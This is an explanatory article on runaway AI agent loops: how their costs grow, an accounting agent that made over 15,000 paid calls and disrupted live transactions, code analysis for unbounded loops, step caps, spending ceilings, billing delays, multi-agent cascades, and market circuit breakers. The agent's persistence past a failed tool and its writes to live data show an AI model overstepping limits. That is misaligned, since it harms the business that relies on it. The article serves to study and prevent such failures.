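The cost grows faster than the number of attempts. A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the agent's program typically resends the history of the task each time, including old tool results and error messages. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. If each pass adds k tokens to the history, pass number i sends about i·k tokens, and n passes send

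k + 2k + … + n·k = k·n(n+1)/2,

or about k·n²/2 if n is large. Ten times as many passes therefore cost about a hundred times as much. With 2,000 new tokens per pass and an invented price of $3 per million tokens, 20 passes cost $1.26 and 200 passes cost about $121.

Some providers charge less for resent text that they have recently processed, but the total cost still grows quadratically. This growth ends when the history reaches the most text that the model can read at once. Then either the run fails, or the program drops older material and each further pass costs about the same. Dropping material may also remove the agent's record of what it has already tried.

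*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple loop of this kind in the code of a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. If the answers stay empty, the program keeps calling the model with a longer history each time, because nothing limits the number of repeats.

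### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, Mandiant. A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, and the tool it called to format the record failed, but the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up charges of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

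On these figures, the average call cost about $3.30 and the agent made more than four calls per second. It probably made many calls in parallel, because an agent that waited for each answer before making the next call is unlikely to have been that fast.

At the average rate, a $500 spending ceiling would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. A rate limit of one call per second would have reduced the first hour's bill to about $12,000, but the agent could have continued into the next hour. Churchill recommends using both, with a check before each paid call. He also argues that an agent should stop and ask a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve, which would have ended this run when the formatting tool first failed.

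A spending limit does not prevent other damage. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, so it could make many wrong entries in 150 calls. Churchill points out that an agent with permission only to propose corrections could not have altered live data, though it could still have wasted money.

It is unclear how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Its text lists 19 cases of financial harm, including charges from loops, but one of its charts lists only 10. Cyera sells security software, and a collection of known failures cannot show what share of agents fail.

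### Searching code for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built a program that reads an agent's source code and checks in advance whether a loop could keep making costly calls or adding to the stored history without an effective limit.

This is harder than searching for loop commands in the code, because most developers build agents with frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts), which can create a loop from a few settings. For example, a developer may register a search tool in one file and connect it to the model in another. The framework then passes results back and forth between the tool and the model, although neither file contains a visible loop.

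The program works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for eight different frameworks into one common description, which records model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits.
2. It connects these elements in a graph, with an arrow wherever one can lead to another.
3. It finds groups of elements that can all reach one another, which means that execution can go round in a circle. It keeps those that an agent can enter and that contain costly calls or a growing history.
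4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole circle. An exit that depends on the model's answer does not count, because the model might never give that answer.

This produced 340 candidate loops in 6,549 public Python projects. A language model discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. These were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the sample.

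| Type of loop | Loops found | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or rejected answers return to the model | 17 | 10 |
| The model keeps asking for tools | 16 | 11 |
| Agents keep answering one another | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow leads back to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| A message re-enters as new input | 7 | 2 |
| An outer program or evaluator sends work back | 5 | 4 |

Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, accounted for 45 of the 68 loops. They may be more popular than the others, so the count does not show that they are more dangerous.

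The 0.7% figure probably underestimates the share of projects with this flaw. When the researchers checked places that two general-purpose AI tools had flagged, they found seven loops that their own program had missed. The program also cannot detect an agent that makes no progress because of the meaning of its text. The step that uses a language model is somewhat unstable too. In three runs with the same settings, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and with a smaller model it kept only 41.

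However, the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code and did not report how often the loops run away in use. A loop that depends on a model repeatedly returning malformed answers may almost always end after one or two passes. The danger is the rare run that does not end, which ordinary testing can easily miss.

### Step caps, retry caps, spending ceilings and repeated calls

The main agent frameworks already include limits. Hou and colleagues list caps on the number of steps or turns in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's software for building agents. Developers may leave these limits out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

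| Limit | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Ends a run after a set number of passes | An outer loop that starts the run again |
| Retry cap | Ends repeated attempts at one failed action | The same failure reached through another tool |
| Spending ceiling | Refuses a call that would exceed a total | Charges that another company bills |
| Repeated-call detection | Stops an agent that makes the same call again and again | Calls that differ slightly each time |

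Nested loops are the main weakness of step caps. Suppose an agent may take ten turns before an evaluator checks its work, and gets another ten each time the evaluator sends the work back. If nothing limits the evaluator, the agent can run forever. If the evaluator allows five rounds and a third program may start the whole job three times, the agent can take up to 10·5·3 = 150 turns. Limits on separate layers multiply, as retries do in a chain of cloud services.

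A developer can also end the wrong loop by mistake. In a project called bisheng, Hou and colleagues found a command that appears to stop the agent from calling tools but ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools the model requested in one answer. The outer loop keeps calling the model.

A spending ceiling is harder to apply when an agent makes calls in parallel. Suppose an agent has $5 left and starts ten calls at once, each costing $4. If the program compares each call's cost with the recorded balance, all ten pass and the agent spends $40. To prevent this, the program has to set aside each call's maximum cost before starting the call and return any unused amount afterward.

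Repeated-call detection can stop a runaway agent sooner than the other limits. A program might record each tool call with its exact inputs and stop the agent after the fifth identical one. An agent that changes a date format or rewords a search each time would avoid detection, even if all its attempts fail for the same reason. Looser matching would catch more such cases but also stop useful repetition, such as checking every minute whether a long calculation has finished.

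Agents can also exhaust resources other than money. Galileo Research (2026) describes a case in which email attachments and an agent's growing memory used up storage until the service failed, without anyone notifying the owner. Neither a step cap nor a ceiling on model costs would necessarily have prevented this.

### The price of stopping too early

A low cap stops some agents that would have succeeded. Suppose each pass has a 10% chance of completing a solvable task, regardless of earlier passes. The share of solvable tasks still unfinished after n passes is then 0.9ⁿ. The last column of the table uses the same invented token price as above.

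| Step cap | Solvable tasks lost | Cost of a run that never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | $0.33 |
| 20 | 12% | $1.26 |
| 40 | 1.5% | $4.92 |
| 80 | 0.02% | $19.44 |

Raising the cap from 10 to 20 lets almost another quarter of the solvable tasks finish and adds less than a dollar to the cost of a task that can never succeed. In a batch of 1,000 tasks, ten of which can never succeed, raising it from 40 to 80 would let only about 14 more finish and would add about $190 to the bill, or roughly $13 for each additional finished task. That would be a low price for repairing a fault in a payment system but too expensive for sorting an email.

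The example is probably too favourable to high caps. Easy tasks finish early, so those that remain after 40 passes are harder than average, and their chance of success on each further pass is likely below 10%. A company could estimate its own curve from past runs by recording how many passes each successful task needed. But if existing caps cut off some of those runs, the records would understate the benefit of a higher cap.

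An agent that stops without explanation also wastes the work it has done. A softer design would pause at the limit and ask a person whether to continue. This lets useful runs continue, but someone must be available and must look closely enough to notice when an agent is repeating itself without making progress.

### What a developer can prove before a run

The worst case of a complicated job is hard to predict if its steps can send work back to one another. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to calculate it in advance. The paper's basic unit has a worker that attempts a step, a gate that checks the result and a limit on the number of attempts. The worker cannot change the gate, and its own claim to have finished does not count.

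Suppose a job has several steps and step v allows at most m_v attempts. Without any way back, the whole job takes at most M attempts, where M is the sum of all the m_v. Now let a failure in a later step reopen an earlier one that had already passed its check. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a repair. It gives the reopened steps their attempts back, so the total is no longer limited to M. If the whole job may use at most R repairs, the number of attempts is at most

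(R + 1)·M.

A job with three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs can make at most 3 × 4 × (1 + 2) = 36 attempts. If each attempt costs at most $2, the job costs at most $72.

The proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt lowers the attempts left and does not change the repairs left. A repair may raise the attempts left, but it permanently lowers the repairs left. There can be at most M attempts between repairs, and R repairs divide the job into at most R + 1 such stretches, so the job must end.

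The repairs have to come from one budget for the whole job. If each step had its own repair allowance, and reopening a step restored that allowance along with its attempts, two steps could send work back to each other forever without either running out of repairs.

A limit on attempts does not limit spending unless each attempt has a maximum cost. If a program checks a $10 ceiling only between attempts, an agent that has spent $9 can begin an attempt that costs $8 and finish at $17. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore enforce the ceiling during an attempt. They also reserve part of the budget so that an agent forced to stop can still write a handover note for whoever continues the work.

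Their paper also reports that they six times found a limit they had declared in a readable place but had not enforced anywhere. One of their own propositions assumed such a limit. A proof that a loop ends because it has a budget does not guarantee that the loop will end if the software ignores the budget. Someone who read the settings would have believed that the limit was working. A direct test is to give an agent an impossible task and a very low limit, then see whether it stops.

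The checks used as gates also needed testing. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue of agent loops, 47 checks that had passed review could accept work simply because the thing they were supposed to check was missing. For example, a check for invented legal citations looked only for publications on its list, so it missed invented cases cited to any other publication. After repairing the checks, the researchers deliberately damaged 209 pieces of work, and the checks rejected all of them. But the checks accepted 23.3% of the work damaged in new ways.

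An imperfect check gives a large budget a second drawback. If every attempt is faulty and the check wrongly accepts each one with an independent probability of 23.3%, the chance that it accepts one within four attempts is

1 − 0.767⁴,

or about 65%. A generous budget then makes it more likely that the job ends with faulty work marked as finished. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an agent may repeat a mistake that the check reliably catches, but the calculation is a reason not to treat extra attempts as harmless.

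### Alerts that arrive after the money is gone

A cloud budget may only alert the owner to spending, not stop it. Even a budget that triggers a block may act too late. According to InfoQ (2026), the logs of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, show within minutes that someone has started a machine or called a model, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. AWS lets customers block further use when spending passes a threshold, but the block has to wait until AWS updates the budget figures, so someone with a stolen key can keep spending for hours.

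At the speed of Mandiant's accounting agent, a one-hour delay costs $50,000 and a full day would cost $1.2 million. An alert based on the agent's calls that stopped it within five minutes would have limited the bill to about $4,200. This earlier alert is less precise, because it shows that an agent is making many calls but not what they will cost. A company would have to estimate the cost from the type of call and accept some false alarms.

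Setting a low budget can give an account owner false confidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, an Australian AI consultant named Jesse Davies received a bill of about $18,400 overnight. An attacker had found a forgotten key in one of his published projects and sent more than 60,000 requests, and the charges went far past his $1,400 spending cap. The cap would also have failed to stop a runaway agent making the same calls.

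Even a hard limit covers only the charges it can measure. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, discusses an agent that ran up an AWS bill by ordering computers and other infrastructure through its tools. A limit on calls to the language model would not have counted those purchases. The agent might spend ten cents on model calls while deciding to rent a machine that costs $1,000 a month. To limit spending on both model calls and purchases, a company needs a check when the agent uses a tool, before the purchase goes through.

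Hard limits can also interrupt useful work. If all of a company's agents share one account with a ceiling of $1,000 a day, a single runaway agent can use up the money and stop the others. Separate budgets prevent this, but they can leave one agent with unused money while another runs short. A company might also prefer to let an agent that handles customer payments exceed its budget rather than stop halfway through a transaction.

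### Agents that keep answering one another

When agents communicate, one agent's answer becomes another's input. Each agent may behave sensibly by replying to the messages it receives, while the conversation as a whole achieves nothing. Galileo Research describes two agents that kept talking for about an hour and concludes that systems with several agents need explicit stopping conditions.

The number of agents determines whether such a loop only continues or also grows. Suppose N agents share a group chat, and each replies to any message from another with probability q. One message then leads on average to

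g = q·(N − 1)

replies. Two agents that always reply have a gain of 1, so they exchange messages forever at a steady rate. With ten agents, the gain exceeds 1 as soon as each replies to more than one message in nine. If each replies to half of them, the gain is 4.5, and a single message leads to about 1,800 messages in the fifth round alone.

A limit on the total length of a conversation stops a runaway loop, whatever its gain. Fourteen of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed were conversations between agents with no such limit. A cap of 50 messages per agent is much weaker, because ten agents can still send 500 messages, and the total has no fixed limit if agents can invite others.

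Messages in a single chat are easy to count, but an agent may also contact agents elsewhere, which may contact others. A counter could travel with each message, as WhatsApp's hidden forwarding counter does, and end the chain after a set number of relays. This would limit only the length of each chain, so with a gain of 4.5, a limit of five relays would still allow about 2,400 messages.

A budget that the agents divide among themselves would be stricter. Suppose the first message carries an allowance of 100 further messages. Each reply uses one of them and receives a share of what is left, and the shares can't add up to more than the remainder. The conversation then produces at most 100 further messages, however many agents join it. The single repair budget in *Bounded Loops* follows the same principle. However, a useful branch of the conversation can run out of messages while another leaves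 its share unused.

### Brakes for markets of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider much larger groups of agents, which buy services from one another and divide up tasks. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in such a network rather than in a single system. They expect its arrival to depend partly on friction. If connecting agents remains costly, the network stays sparse. If common standards make it almost free, the network may grow faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

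Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They note that one layer can catch what another misses only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. One event in 10,000 gets past all four if the failures are independent, but one in ten does if all four layers miss the same events.

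The first market rule is insulation, which would separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved channels, and a person would check actions such as payments before they affected the real world. This would break many feedback loops at the point where they can do harm, but the checks would be slow. If agents proposed 10,000 such actions a day and each check took two minutes, checking them all would take 333 hours, the daily work of about 42 people. Those people might also start approving requests without reading them.

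The proposal also includes tiered circuit breakers, which respond more strongly as a measured quantity crosses one threshold after another. Fast agents leave little time between the tiers. Suppose activity in a market grows with a gain of 1.2 and each round takes one second. It rises tenfold in

ln(10)/ln(1.2) = 12.6 rounds,

or about 13 seconds. If the second threshold is ten times as high as the first, nobody can investigate the first alarm before the second one goes off. But suppose the first tier automatically imposes a delay of ten minutes on each transaction. The same tenfold rise then takes more than two hours, which gives people time to find the cause and decide whether to stop the market.

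A mandatory delay on every transaction would provide that warning without a trigger, but it would also slow harmless transactions. A job with ten purchases that depend on one another would take at least 100 minutes longer. An operator could exempt small purchases, but agents could then split a large purchase into many small ones. Delays that begin only at a threshold avoid most of this slowdown, although agents that expect the threshold to be reached may rush to trade first, as in the magnet effect on stock markets.

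The gain in such a market may depend on how similar the agents are. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents built from copies of the same model could be less likely to work against each other. That similarity may also be dangerous, because a false report about a supplier that leads one copy to cancel its orders may lead thousands of others to do the same within seconds. A halt in a stock market gives buyers with different opinions time to appear, but a halt among identical agents may not, unless people or other kinds of agent also take part.

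### Who could stop agents in different companies

A company can limit its own agents, and the operator of a market can refuse transactions that break the market's rules. When a loop runs across several companies, each sees only part of it. A model provider sees calls to its models, a cloud company sees the machines that an agent rents, and a payment company sees transfers. Any of them could cut off an agent's access, but each may be unable to tell that a sudden rise in the activity it sees is part of a larger runaway loop.

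Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome, and that central oversight may not be possible. Their insulated market partly solves the problem by letting one operator control who enters and what leaves. It does not help with agents that trade outside it, and strict rules give agents a reason to trade there. Stock exchanges had a similar problem in 2010, even with common regulators, because the five-second pause covered futures but not shares.

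Rules built into the standards that agents use to communicate would cover more agents than the rules of one market. A standard could require every request to include its remaining budget and the identity of the person or company responsible for it. However, each company's software would have to pass on the correct remaining budget. An agent could avoid the limit by starting a new request with a fresh budget, much as re-sent files avoid WhatsApp's forwarding counter. Payment companies and cloud providers might be better placed to enforce a limit, because an agent cannot easily do without them.

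Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network rather than today's agents, so the right thresholds and delays are still guesswork. The hour-long conversation that Galileo Research describes involved only two agents, so it doesn't show how a market of thousands would behave. For a first estimate, researchers could give one agent in a simulated market a false price and count the transactions that follow. If a mistaken purchase leads to a cascade that averages five purchases, including the first, the formula 1/(1−g) implies a gain of 0.8. Repeating the test with more agents, and with a mixture of models, would show whether the gain approaches 1 as the market grows. The researchers could then add a delay or a circuit breaker and measure how much it reduces the cascades and how many ordinary purchases it holds up.
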